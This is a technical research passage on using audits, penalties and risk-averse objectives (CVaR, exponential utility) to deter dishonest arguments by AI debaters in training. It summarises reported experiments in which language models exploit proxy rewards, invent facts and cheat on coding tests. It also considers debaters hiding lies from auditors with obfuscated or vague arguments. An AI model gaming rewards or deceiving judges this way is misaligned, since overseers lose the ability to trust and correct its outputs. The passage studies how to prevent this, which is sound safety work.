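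β also has to match the scale of the returns. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the entropic measure, their name for this certainty equivalent, is not a coherent risk measure, whereas CVaR is. Coherence requires, among other things, that doubling every return doubles the score. Under exponential utility, doubling every return has the same effect on the ranking as doubling β. A penalty of 5 on a gain of 1 just fails to deter at β = 1. If the designer scores the same debates out of 2 instead of 1 and doubles the penalty to match, it deters comfortably.

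### Why economists do not recommend the largest fine

Polinsky and Shavell (1979) proved in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that when offenders are risk-averse, the best fine may be below the largest one they could pay. Becker's case for rare checks and heavy fines is therefore not necessarily stronger with risk-averse offenders, even if severity counts for more than certainty.

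Polinsky and Shavell explain why in their later survey. Suppose the state raises the fine and cuts policing so that deterrence stays the same. If offenders are risk-averse, it can cut the chance of punishment more than proportionally, so the average fine paid per offense falls, and taxes have to make up the lost revenue. The people who offend anyway are no better off, because the lower average fine only compensates them for bearing more risk. If they are risk-averse enough, the lost revenue exceeds the saving on police.

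Kaplow puts a number on the cost of bearing risk. An offender with β = 0.1 who faces a 4% chance of a fine of 2.24 would pay 0.1 to be rid of the threat, although the average fine is only 0.0896. The difference of about 0.01 is a loss to the offender that nobody else gains. For the debater at β = 1 with a penalty of 5.15, the average penalty is about 0.05, but the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 1. The cost of bearing risk, which a legislator would count against the policy, therefore accounts for about 95% of the deterrence.

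Polinsky and Shavell's original argument relied on offences that are worth committing, such as breaking a contract when performing it would cost more than the breach. Kaplow extends it to acts that society would like to prevent altogether. He supposes that 90% of people would gain 0.1 from an act, 10% would gain 1, and the act does harm of 1. When enforcement is expensive, the best policy is to deter only the first group, with a 0.6% chance of a fine of 9.84, although offenders could pay about 11.9. When enforcement is cheap, the best policy is to deter everyone, including the people whose gain equals the harm. Deterring this second group would not be worthwhile if they were risk-neutral, but because they are risk-averse, it has the benefit of sparing them the risk of a fine.

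Most of these premises fail for a language model in training, so the main argument for a moderate fine does not carry over. A penalty raises no revenue, a transcript's very low utility does not in itself harm the designer, and a debater has no wealth to limit the penalty.

The argument about mistakes does carry over. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the law punishes only people at fault and makes no errors, everyone complies, nobody bears risk, and the largest fine is best again. An audit that penalises only proven dishonesty is a rule of this type. Errors restore the case for moderate fines, and Kaplow makes a similar point about people who break a rule because they misunderstood it. The equivalent in debate is an honest argument that an auditor finds faulty. Exponential utility magnifies the penalty for that argument exactly as it magnifies the penalty for a lie, which narrows the range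 of safe penalties.

Kaplow assumes that offenders cannot insure themselves, and points out that with fair insurance they would buy full cover and behave as if they were risk-neutral. A training run can provide such insurance by accident. If the designer averages returns over eight transcripts and only then applies the exponential, the gains from seven uncaught lies offset part of the penalty for the one that an audit catches. This is exactly equivalent to dividing β by eight. At β = 1 and a 1% audit rate, it raises the required penalty from 5.15 to about 21. To avoid this, the designer has to apply the exponential to each transcript's return before averaging.

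### The cost in samples and noise

Exponential utility is harder to learn from than an average, and several results from 2026 establish how much harder it can be in the worst case. Essakine and Vernade study how many episodes a learner needs to identify a nearly optimal policy with high confidence in an unknown environment with finitely many states and actions. Their lower bound grows in proportion to exp(βG), where G is the largest return an episode can produce when rewards are never negative. Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

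Bahrami and colleagues find the same exponential growth for a learner that can query a simulator at any chosen point. Earlier guarantees in that setting grew with the square of this factor. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, by the same authors (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026), shows that the growth is also unavoidable in the worst case for a learner that has only a fixed dataset.

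None of these papers models debate, but the factor indicates the scale. Adding a constant to every return does not affect the ranking, so G corresponds to the gap between the best and worst returns, which for a dishonest debater is F. At β = 1, exp(βF) is about 173 for a penalty of 5.15, about 22,000 for a penalty of 10, and above 10⁴³ for a penalty of 100. A designer who adds strong risk aversion but keeps the penalty of 100 that ordinary training needs would face the last of these factors.

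The factor is much less alarming at the break-even penalty. The deterrence condition then gives exp(βF) = 1 + (exp(βg) − 1)/p, which at β = 1 is about 1.7 times the average number of debates between audits, and any method that learns from audits has to wait for some to happen. Essakine and Vernade's proof uses a worst case for a risk-averse learner in which failures occur with probability about exp(−βH), where H is both the length of an episode and its maximum return. With H = 10 and β = 1, that is one failure in 22,000 episodes. A designer who audits one debate in a hundred faces an easier problem, provided the audits reliably find the lies.

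The noise in a gradient estimate has the same origin. Suppose a batch contains 64 arguments, all dishonest, with 1% audits, F = 10 and β = 1. The true certainty equivalent is −4.40, but about 53% of such batches contain no caught lie and give an estimate of 1. A batch with exactly one caught lie gives −4.84. In that batch, the caught lie has a transformed return of about −8,100 and the other 63 arguments have 0.63 each, so that single transcript determines almost the entire update.

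Granados and Pacheco say existing methods are unstable because they compute the gradient from whole episodes and scale it by the exponential of the return. To demonstrate a related problem, they trained networks to predict exponentiated returns at four settings of β in a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the risk-averse settings, the predictions and gradients shrank almost to zero, because negating a large positive return and then exponentiating it gives a tiny number. In the risk-seeking settings, they became enormous. A risk-averse debater with heavy penalties would also have enormous predictions and gradients, because its extreme returns are negative.

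The remedy is to have the network predict the logarithm of the exponentiated return, then rescale and clip the gradient. With these changes the learner found optimal policies at all four settings, up from one. A debater trained on one return per transcript does not need such a prediction network, but its designer may well want to rescale and clip for the same reasons. Rescaling every transformed return by the same factor is harmless because it preserves the ratio of penalty to gain, but clipping can shrink the penalty relative to the gain. At β = 1, clipping transformed returns at −20 leaves a penalty of about 20.6 against a gain of 0.63, which deters dishonesty only if audits cover more than 3% of debates.

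## Does either method get more deterrence out of each audit?

Both risk-averse objectives let the designer deter dishonesty with a smaller penalty, but audits are the expensive part, and a smaller penalty does not in itself reduce the number needed. This section therefore compares the methods by how many dishonest transcripts auditors have to check before training can reliably detect that dishonesty earns less than honesty. A method that needs fewer checks gets more deterrence out of each audit. Nobody appears to have published this count for debaters, so the formulas below are derived from the same simplified returns as before.

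### How many audits training needs

Without an audit, a debater that writes only dishonest arguments receives an average return equal to the gain g, with variance σ² from the judge's verdicts. An audit happens with probability p and subtracts the penalty F. Honest arguments return 0 on average, and the calculation treats that average as known. Dishonest arguments therefore return pF − g less than honest ones on average, and a single dishonest return has variance σ² + p(1 − p)F².

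Averaging over n transcripts divides the variance by n. The shortfall is therefore z standard errors from zero when

n = z²(σ² + p(1 − p)F²)/(pF − g)².

Auditors will have checked about pn of these transcripts. With z = 2, the estimate has the right sign about 98% of the time. The table gives the numbers for ordinary training with p = 1% and g = σ = 1.

| Penalty | Dishonest transcripts needed | Audits among them |
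|---|---|---|
| 101 | 4.1 million | 40,800 |
| 110 | 48,300 | 483 |
| 150 | 3,580 | 36 |
| 200 | 1,590 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 489 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 404 | 4.0 |

At F = 200, 1,590 lies earn about 1,590 before penalties, and each caught lie loses 200. Lying therefore looks unprofitable once auditors have caught eight lies. They catch 16 on average, so even an unlucky sample usually shows that lying is unprofitable. At F = 110, auditors need to catch 440 of 48,300 lies to show this, and they catch 483 on average. Because 483 is only slightly more than 440, the result is reliable only with a very large sample.

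Almost all the uncertainty comes from randomly selecting who gets audited. At F = 200, this selection contributes 396 to the variance and the judge's verdicts contribute 1, so a more consistent judge would hardly reduce the number of audits.

A penalty of 101 is enough in Becker's theory, but it is only just above the threshold and so requires a large number of audits (40,800). Becker's theory assumes an offender who already knows the odds. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the same assumption about people who might misreport their circumstances to claim a benefit. They know how often the agency audits each type of claim and choose the most profitable report. Anyone who does even slightly better by telling the truth tells it, and a higher penalty can only help the agency. A debater in training has to learn the odds from its own sampled transcripts, so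 it helps to set the penalty well above the threshold.

### A floor of about four audits

As F grows, the number of audits falls towards z²(1 − p), which is 3.96 here. No penalty gets it lower.

CVaR can reach this floor with a small penalty, because with the right cap it amounts to averaging capped returns. In the earlier example with a cap of 0 and F = 10, the capped return from a lie averages −0.09 with a variance of 0.80, so training needs 396 transcripts and 3.96 audits. At F = 2, the average is −0.01 and the variance is 0.0099, which again gives 3.96 audits. The number of audits doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, as long as the penalty exceeds g. Ordinary training needs a penalty of about 10,000 to match this.

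No objective that scores each transcript by its return can do better. Suppose it values an honest argument at 0, an uncaught lie at a, and a caught lie at −b. Because an uncaught lie returns more than an honest argument, a sensible objective cannot value it at less, so a is at least 0. Repeating the calculation with these values, and without noise from the judge, gives

audits needed = z²(1 − p) × [p(a + b)/(p(a + b) − a)]².

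The bracket equals 1 when a = 0, which the cap achieves, and exceeds 1 otherwise. Under exponential utility with β = 1, a penalty of 6 requires about 12 audits, and a penalty of 10 requires about 4.02 audits. Exponential utility therefore gets close to the floor, as ordinary training does when the penalty is very large.

The floor reflects how long it takes for an audit to happen. If each debate has a 1% chance of being audited, auditors have a 98% chance of catching at least one lie in 396 dishonest debates. If they catch none, lying looks at least as good as honesty in every transcript in the sample, whatever the objective. The normal approximation behind the formula is crude for so few events, but this direct calculation agrees with it.

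In practice, auditors have to check more transcripts than this minimum, for two reasons. First, random audits also fall on honest transcripts. If only a quarter of arguments are dishonest, auditors have to check about 16 transcripts to include four dishonest ones, and if 5% are dishonest, about 80. Second, audits may miss lies. If an audit finds only half of the lies it examines, the minimum number of dishonest transcripts to check doubles to about eight.

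Variation in honest returns matters more to the comparison, because it removes CVaR's indifference to the size of the penalty. Suppose that, even after capping, honest arguments and uncaught lies both vary around the same average with variance s², and that catching a lie lowers its return by F − g. The number of audits is then

z²[1 − p + s²/(p(F − g)²)].

With s = 1 and 1% audits, CVaR needs about 9 audits at F = 10, 29 at F = 5 and 404 at F = 2. Judge noise that is negligible beside a penalty of 200 obscures a penalty of 2. CVaR still has a large advantage, since a penalty of about 6.8 is enough for it to match the 16 audits that ordinary training needs at F = 200. But a designer with a noisy judge can't choose a penalty just above the gain and expect the audits to work.

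Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a cleverer objective could not replace audits in a closely related setting. They consider a model trained against an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. If the checker behaves the same way whether or not some of the responses it accepts are wrong, the prompts, responses and verdicts have the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor that sees only this record can tell the cases apart. They also prove that no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without making correct ones rarer.

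Audits supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues prove that if a correction built from audits is strong enough to outweigh the reward for errors, it makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely at the current stage of training. That condition plays the same role as pF > g. A judge who cannot see the flaw in an obfuscated argument is in much the same position as the checker in their paper, and averaging the judge's votes differently will not reveal the flaw.

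The audit rate also must not fall as the penalty grows. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin et al., 2026) analyses a game in which the auditor is a trained model that earns reward for each catch and loses some for each check. When neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the audit rate equals the gain from misbehaving divided by the penalty. Doubling the penalty therefore halves the audit rate and leaves the share of honest answers unchanged, because that share depends only on the auditor's rewards. This balance is generally unstable, according to the paper. A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance and choosing transcripts at random.

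### Rare and severe, or frequent and mild?

The same formula predicts the effect of Becker's trade between audit frequency and penalty size. In this case, the audit rate varies under ordinary training while the expected penalty stays at 2, twice the gain.

| Audit rate | Penalty | Audits needed | Dishonest transcripts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 15.9 | 1,590 |
| 5% | 40 | 15.4 | 308 |
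| 20% | 10 | 13.6 | 68 |

The number of audits needed to deter dishonesty barely changes when audits become rarer, but reaching that number takes far more debates. If training runs have a fixed length, frequent audits should therefore deter better because there are more of them. Deterrence per audit should be about the same.

Wang and colleagues ran the closest available test. They trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to answer user prompts, using scores from a small "proxy" reward model that it could learn to exploit. Two larger reward models supplied a "gold" score, which stood for true quality. The difference between the proxy and gold scores measured the reward that quality did not justify.

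Without audits, the model learned to exploit the proxy. Formatting alone accounted for about 35% of the unjustified reward. When asked about studies, laws and companies that did not exist, the trained model invented details in 97% of cases, up from 83% before this training.

An audit replaced the proxy score with the gold score. If the unjustified part exceeded a tolerance, the audit also imposed a fine of F times the excess. Wang and colleagues set the tolerance so that 90% of the responses written before this training fell below it. They paired audit rates (p) of 2%, 5% and 20% with F values of 50, 20 and 5, so that the expected fine per unit of excess, pF, was always 1. They had tested pF values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 in short pilot runs, and only a value of 1 closed a substantial part (44%) of the gap between training without audits and training entirely on gold scores.

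Each run lasted 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, or 307,200 responses. Because audits feed gold scores into training, the gold score was no longer an independent measure of success. Instead, two judge models from another family compared the final model's answers to 300 prompts with those it gave before reinforcement learning, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons that the final model won and the share of the gain in proxy score not matched by a gain in gold score. The last two columns are calculated from the audit rates and the win rates.

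| Condition | Win rate | Unmatched share of proxy gain | Audits | Gain in win rate per 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% | 41% | 0 | – |
| 2%, F = 50 | 67.2% | 20% | 6,100 | 0.10 points |
| 5%, F = 20 | 70.9% | 21% | 15,400 | 0.28 points |
| 20%, F = 5 | 71.4% | 11% | 61,400 | 0.08 points |
| 5%, no fine | 68.0% | 37% | 15,400 | 0.09 points |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 73.1% | 5% | 25,200 | 0.26 points |

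Each row averages three runs. Across the three conditions with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). This met the criterion Wang and colleagues had set beforehand for evidence that certainty deters better than severity, which was a positive slope whose interval excluded zero. They had also decided that an interval within 3 percentage points of zero would be consistent with Becker.

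But the 20% condition had ten times as many audits as the 2% condition, and the advantage of frequent audits disappears when the gain is divided by the number of audits. The win rate rose by 0.08 points per thousand audits at 20%, and by 0.10 at 2%. The 5% condition looks the most efficient, but its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points against a total gain of 4.3. The total gain at 2% was only 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from no gain. The experiment therefore supports frequent audits for a run of fixed length, but provides little evidence about which schedule gets more out of each audit.

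The win rate also measures answer quality, which is only loosely related to deterrence. Another measure is the share of the proxy gain that gold scores did not match. The 2% audits with severe fines halved this share, doing as well as the 5% audits with fines, while 5% audits without fines hardly reduced it. The gold score under the severe 2% audits was nearly the same as without audits (1.72 compared with 1.67), so the share must have fallen mainly because the model collected less unjustified reward. This suggests that the rare, severe fines discouraged exploitation, but the model did not learn to write noticeably better answers. The measure is not neutral, because audited runs train partly on the gold score, but few responses received a gold score at a 2% audit rate.

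### What the fines did to training

Wang and colleagues did not divide advantages by the group's spread. Li and colleagues proved that, without this division, fines with the same expected value (pF) change the average update by the same amount. The likely explanations for the different results at the same expected fine are therefore the gold scores that audits provide and the noise in individual updates.

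Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. The most negative advantage in training was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −28.7 with 2% audits, so a few fined responses dominated any update that included them. Fines were also scarce at the 2% audit rate, with about one per step at the start of training, compared with about ten at 20%. Each step at the 2% rate checked about 10 of 512 responses, and only about one in ten responses exceeded the tolerance at that stage. The 6,100 audits over a whole run far exceed the floor of four, but each update uses only the few audits in its own batch.

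The condition without fines tested whether better scoring explained the improvement. At a 5% audit rate, gold scores alone raised the win rate by 1.4 points, while gold scores and fines together raised it by 4.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence caused most of the improvement. This is reasonable for 5% audits, but they ran no such control at 20%, where four times as many responses train on gold scores. Two runs that used gold scores for every response, without fines, gained 9.1 points. A straight line between that result and the 5% control gives a rough estimate of 2.6 points from gold scores alone at 20%, more than half of the 4.8 observed. Better scoring could therefore account for much of the slope of 0.039.

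Neither problem has an exact counterpart in debate. An audit that finds an honest argument sound need not change its score. These fines grew with the excess, whereas a debate penalty for proven dishonesty is usually all or nothing. The model was also small, the reward models were the final measure of quality, and no opponent argued against the answers. Wang and colleagues tested only one combination of model and proxy in the audit experiment. They ran their probes for invented facts only on models trained without audits, so it is unknown whether audits made the model more truthful.

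### Choosing which transcripts to audit

Another possible way to get more from each audit is to target suspicious transcripts. Wang and colleagues compared random audits with a rule that audited a response whenever the proxy scored it much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. They set the threshold to catch 5% of responses, but the two proxies' scores diverged further as the model changed, and the rule audited 8.2%. It achieved the highest win rate of any partial audit, but its gain per thousand audits was 0.26 points, about the same as for random audits at 5%.

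Li and colleagues found a much larger advantage for targeting in the coding experiments of *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. Their models initially cheated on about a quarter of programming tasks by passing a weak test without solving the problem. In one set of experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, auditors could check a third of the responses that passed. Random checks of individual responses left the cheating rate at 46–56% by the end of training, similar to the 53% without audits. Checking groups with few passing responses first brought the rate close to zero with about half as many audits. Training reinforces a cheating response most when few others in its group pass, so correcting it there has the greatest effect.

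The simple condition pF > g helps explain why random audits failed. A response that cheated successfully earned 3.5 and one that failed the test earned 0.5, so the gain from cheating was 3. A caught response received −2.5, so the penalty was 6. With a third of passing responses audited, the expected penalty was about 2, less than the gain. These runs divided advantages by the group's spread, so the condition is only a guide. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, chose their expected fine because it worked in pilot runs, and they started before the model had learned to exploit the proxy.

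A second task, in which a 3-billion-parameter model could fake the solution to an arithmetic puzzle, tests this explanation more directly. The gain from cheating was 1, and auditors checked 28% of passing responses. With a penalty of 2, the expected penalty was 0.56, and a run with random audits ended with 50% cheating after 2,368 audits. With a penalty of about 7.1, the expected penalty was 2, and random audits brought cheating below 1% in all three runs, using at most 1,355 audits each. The version with the larger penalty also stopped dividing advantages by the group's spread. This change mattered, since a run that kept the division ended with 19% cheating.

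So a larger penalty did get more deterrence out of fewer audits, as the formula predicts near the threshold. But models trained with heavy random penalties had a solve rate on new puzzles 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with mild penalties and targeted audits. Auditing every response with the mild penalty caused no such drop. Li and colleagues attribute the loss in a closely related scheme to the randomness of the updates and the choice of responses to audit. This fits Wang and colleagues' result at the 2% audit rate, where severe fines reduced exploitation but hardly improved the answers.

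Larger penalties can also only partly make up for fewer audits. In the programming task, Li and colleagues cut the targeted audits to 10% of passing responses and lowered the reward for a caught response from −2.5 to −11.5. Cheating fell to about 2% halfway through training, climbed back to 10%, and reached 45% soon after they continued the run. With 20% audits and the −2.5 reward, cheating ended below 0.3%. Dividing by the group's spread probably contributed, because in a group of 16 it prevents any advantage from falling below −3.75, however large the penalty.

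### What this means for risk-averse training

None of these experiments used CVaR or exponential utility, so applying their results to a risk-averse debater is conjecture, and the predictions differ between the two objectives.

Exponential utility has the same weakness as a severe fine. At β = 1, it would turn a return of −25, about as bad as the worst fined responses at a 2% audit rate, into one of about −72 billion. If the severe fines failed to improve the answers because of a few extreme advantages, exponential utility would make the problem worse unless the designer used a much smaller β or clipped the transformed returns. Either change would weaken deterrence somewhat.

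A cap at the honest return has the opposite effect, because it makes a small penalty enough. If an audit catches one argument in a group of eight dishonest ones, ordinary training with F = 200 gives the caught argument an advantage of −175. With a cap of 0 and F = 10, the advantage is about −7.9, close to the worst advantage that Wang and colleagues saw with frequent, mild fines.

A single cap would be hard to set well in Wang and colleagues' setting, because good honest answers to their varied prompts would not all have earned the same return. A cap low enough to remove the gain from exploitation could also have removed much of the reward for better answers.

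## What does the gradient learn when audits are rarer than the risk level?

CVaR training in effect caps returns at the threshold return, which a training run estimates from each batch of transcripts. When audits are rare, a batch contains few caught lies, and most of the worst 5% of transcripts are ordinary defeats. Training can still deter lying, but if the judge only declares a winner and a loser, the debater has no incentive to win. The figures for debaters below are calculated from the estimator's formula, and the experiments come from other settings, such as Tetris and mazes.

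### One batch of 512 transcripts

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the standard estimator. It sorts the N returns in a batch from worst to best and takes the one at position αN, rounded up, as the estimated threshold v. The estimated gradient is

(1/αN) × the sum of (Rᵢ − v) ∇log π(i) over all transcripts with Rᵢ ≤ v.

Here π(i) is the probability that the debater writes transcript i, and ∇log π(i) is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The weight Rᵢ − v is never positive, so an update can make good transcripts more likely only by making bad ones less likely.

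Suppose a batch has 512 transcripts and α = 5%, so the tail is the worst 26. If the debater lies in 10% of its arguments and auditors check 1% of transcripts, then 0.1% of transcripts contain a caught lie, an average of about 0.5 per batch. About 60% of batches contain none, 31% contain one, and 9% contain more. Lost debates fill the rest of the tail.

Suppose a win returns 1, a defeat returns 0, the penalty is F = 10, and the debater loses half its debates. The 26th worst return is then 0, so v = 0. The table compares the resulting weights with those in ordinary training, which subtracts the batch average.

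| Transcript | Expected number | Return | CVaR weight, α = 5% | Ordinary weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie that won and was caught | 0.5 | −9 | −9 | about −9.5 |
| Defeat | about 256 | 0 | 0 | about −0.5 |
| Any other win | about 256 | 1 | 0 | about +0.5 |

In the 60% of batches without a caught lie, every CVaR weight is zero and the debater does not change. Ordinary training reinforces whatever won in those batches, including uncaught lies, so for deterrence, making no update is better than making the ordinary one. In the other 40%, the CVaR update usually comes from a single transcript. It makes that transcript less likely, and it discourages other lies only to the extent that the network represents them similarly.

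At this rate, reaching the earlier minimum of about four audited lies takes about eight batches, or 40 audits.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) estimates that CVaR training is less sample-efficient than ordinary training by a factor of 1/α (20 at α = 5%), because it discards all but the worst fraction α of each batch. This overstates the problem for deterrence, since caught lies nearly always fall in that fraction, and the estimator uses all of it. The discarded transcripts mainly show how to win.

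### Lowering the risk level towards the audit rate

Lowering α removes ordinary defeats from the tail, so caught lies make up a larger share of it, but the number of caught lies in the batch stays the same.

| Risk level α | Transcripts in the tail | Caught lies per batch | Caught lies as a share of the worst α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 103 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 26 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.5 | 10% |
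| 0.2% | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |

The estimator divides by αN, so lowering α from 5% to 1% multiplies the effect of a caught lie on the gradient by five. This makes the training step larger but adds no new evidence. A designer could get the same effect by raising the learning rate, and an optimizer that rescales its steps would largely undo the increase.

At α = 0.1%, the estimator gives a zero gradient on every batch, even one that contains a caught lie. The tail contains one transcript, so the threshold v equals that transcript's return and the transcript's weight is zero.

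A milder version of this happens when α equals the audit rate. In the exact calculation, setting both to 1% gave a gradient towards honesty from any starting point. But when the gradient is estimated from batches of 512 for a debater that always lies, the tail consists of the six lowest returns in each batch, and about 40% of batches contain six or more caught lies. If those lies all have the same return, v equals that return and the gradient is zero, so the debater learns nothing from the batches with the most caught lies.

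When returns vary more, a small α also makes the estimate noisy because, as Tamar and colleagues point out, the average effectively covers only αN samples. The estimate is biased too, because v comes from the same batch, but they prove that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

### How much harder is CVaR to learn in the worst case?

A better estimator could reduce some of this noise, but part of the difficulty remains for any algorithm. Wang, Kallus and Sun measure it by regret, which is the total CVaR a learner gives up by choosing worse options while it is still learning. For α below one half, they prove that any algorithm choosing among A options over K rounds can face a problem where its expected regret is at least

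√((A − 1)K/α)/(24e).

Regret under the ordinary average grows with √(AK), so CVaR adds a factor of √(1/α), which is about 4.5 at α = 5%, 10 at 1% and 32 at 0.1%. The paper also gives an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so the factor cannot be much larger in this setting.

The proof uses a choice between two win-or-lose gambles. At α = 5%, the first might win 95% of the time and the second 96%. The worst 5% of the first gamble's outcomes are all losses, so its CVaR is 0. The second loses only 4% of the time, so a fifth of its worst 5% are wins and its CVaR is 0.2. A learner needs hundreds of trials to tell a 4% loss rate from a 5% one, and until then it may choose the first gamble and give up 0.2 of CVaR in every round. The same mistake would lower the ordinary average by only 0.01.

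These results assume returns between 0 and 1, and regret grows in proportion to the range of returns. With a penalty of 10, returns can run from −10 to 1, a range of 11. With a penalty of 200, the range is 201. Multiplying 11 by the CVaR factor of 4.5 gives about 49, well below 201. In the worst case, CVaR at 5% with the smaller penalty may therefore be easier to learn than ordinary training with the larger one. This comparison is rough, because a debater's audit problem may not resemble the worst case.

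The number of samples needed depends more strongly on α when a learner applies CVaR at every step to the rewards still to come. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) showed that finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to 1/α in the worst case, and that its algorithm needs at most a number proportional to 1/α². *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proved a lower bound that grows with 1/α². Under this bound, cutting α from 5% to 1% multiplies the minimum number of samples by 25, compared with 5 under the earlier lower bound.

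The newer bound grows more slowly with task length, so neither bound is always larger. For an effective horizon of ten steps, and ignoring constants, the newer bound is larger only when α is below about 1%. Both bounds apply to step-by-step CVaR, which Deng and colleagues describe as more cautious because it steers the learner away from catastrophic states at every point. Training on one return per transcript uses the CVaR of the total return, so the square-root bound is closer to the debater's problem.

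If the bad outcome has a fixed probability, the problem stops getting harder once α falls below the probability of the rarest outcome, because CVaR is then the worst possible return. Deng and colleagues show that the number of samples needed then grows in proportion to one over the rarest outcome's probability. For a debater that always lies under 1% audits, this means on the order of 100 debates, the average wait for an audit. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no fixed number of samples is enough if the bad outcome can be arbitrarily rare. A learner that has never seen the outcome can't tell whether it is impossible or only very unlikely.

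### When every defeat scores the same

In symmetric self-play, a debater argues against a copy of itself, so half of all transcripts are defeats however skilled it becomes. If every defeat returns 0 and the risk level α is below about one half, the tail contains only defeats and perhaps a few caught lies. Defeats get zero weight because their return equals the threshold, and wins get zero weight because their return is above it, so the debater has no incentive to win.

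An honest debater would get credit for winning only if it lost less than a fraction α of its debates. At α = 5%, its CVaR would stay at 0 until its win rate against the current opponent passed 95%, so a change that raised that rate from 50% to 90% would not increase its CVaR.

Leaving out the threshold v does not solve this, because the incentive to avoid losing would then depend entirely on which number stands for a defeat. If a defeat returned −1 instead of 0, every defeat would get a weight of −1, and training would push hard against losing. Tamar and colleagues show that an estimator without v does not converge to the CVaR gradient, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. Ordinary training allows any constant in place of v, but the CVaR gradient requires v itself because the set of worst outcomes shifts as the debater changes.

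Greenberg and colleagues describe the general problem. A policy has a tail barrier of width β if the worst fraction β of its returns are all the same. If β is larger than the risk level α, a small change to the policy cannot affect its CVaR, so the gradient is zero. A batch that happens to contain unusually few bad outcomes could still help, because its estimated threshold would be higher. They use "blindness to success" for a run of updates in which no such batch occurs and training never uses the better outcomes.

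Their Theorem 1 shows how unlikely an escape is. Over n updates with N samples each, the probability of avoiding blindness is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

In the paper's example, α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, and the probability is below one in ten million even over a million updates. The proof first bounds the chance that a single batch contains few enough bad outcomes that the gradient could be nonzero. Otherwise the gradient is zero and the policy does not change, so the same bound applies to the next batch.

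For an honest debater that loses half its debates, β is 50%. With α = 5% and N = 512, the bound on the chance of any escape over a million updates is below one in 10⁸⁴. A larger batch makes an escape even less likely because it follows the true proportions more closely. If each batch includes both sides of every debate, exactly half of its transcripts are defeats and escape is impossible.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a maze. An agent loses a point for each step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and takes 32 points on average. The long route avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at 5%. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes fell in the worst 5%. In most updates, every episode in the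 worst 5% had a return of −32 because the agent had wandered without reaching the guard or the target. The gradient was then zero, and the agent never learned the long route.

Starting from a policy already trained in the ordinary way did not help, because it encouraged the short route. The optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward, did not help either. In a driving game with α = 1%, standard CVaR training ended with a lower CVaR than ordinary training, even though CVaR was the objective it optimized.

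In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found the same flat tail for an untrained policy in a modified maze. They note that a flat tail is especially likely when rewards take only a few values. Luo and Delage add that researchers often overlook the problem because researchers assume continuous rewards.

Tamar and colleagues made that assumption and considered the gap unimportant in practice. They suggested adding a very small amount of noise to discrete rewards, and saw no problem in their experiment with Tetris, whose rewards are discrete. Clearing one to four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so waiting to clear several together earned more. With α = 5% and 1,000 games per update, CVaR training lowered the average score somewhat but improved results in the worst games. The trained policy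 also avoided deep wells, which can earn many points but make the stack higher.

A Tetris game adds up many rewards, so its total can take many values, while a verdict has only two. Adding noise to a debater's returns would satisfy the theory but leave almost no incentive to win. Suppose each return gets a random bonus between 0 and 0.01. The tail then consists of the defeats with the smallest bonuses, and winning slightly more often raises the CVaR at 5% only about a thousandth as much as it raises the average return.

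Penalties still work here because a caught lie is worse than a defeat, so the debater learns only to avoid audit findings. It might respond by writing arguments too vague for any auditor to fault. Such arguments would probably lose, but at α = 5% the objective would not count those losses against the debater. This is a conjecture, as nobody has tried it.

The flat tail's one advantage is that it frees the debater that was stuck lying in 98% of its debates. In symmetric self-play, half the transcripts are defeats even if both sides always lie, so the threshold stays at 0. Honest defeats get no negative weight, and every batch with one or a few caught lies pushes the debater towards honesty, whatever its starting point.

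### The saving comes from the lost incentive

A higher risk level would restore the incentive to win, but it would also remove the reduction in the penalty. Suppose an honest argument loses a fraction L of its debates and an obfuscated one always wins. If α is below L, honest play has a CVaR of 0 and the penalty must exceed α/p, as before.

If α is at least L, the worst fraction α of honest debates includes some wins, and the CVaR is 1 − L/α. Honesty is then better when F > L/p, the same condition as under ordinary training. The table shows the result for L = 50% and an audit rate of 1%.

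| Risk level α | Penalty needed | Incentive to win |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 | none |
| 20% | more than 20 | none |
| 40% | more than 40 | none |
| 60% | more than 50 | yes |
| 100% (ordinary average) | more than 50 | yes |

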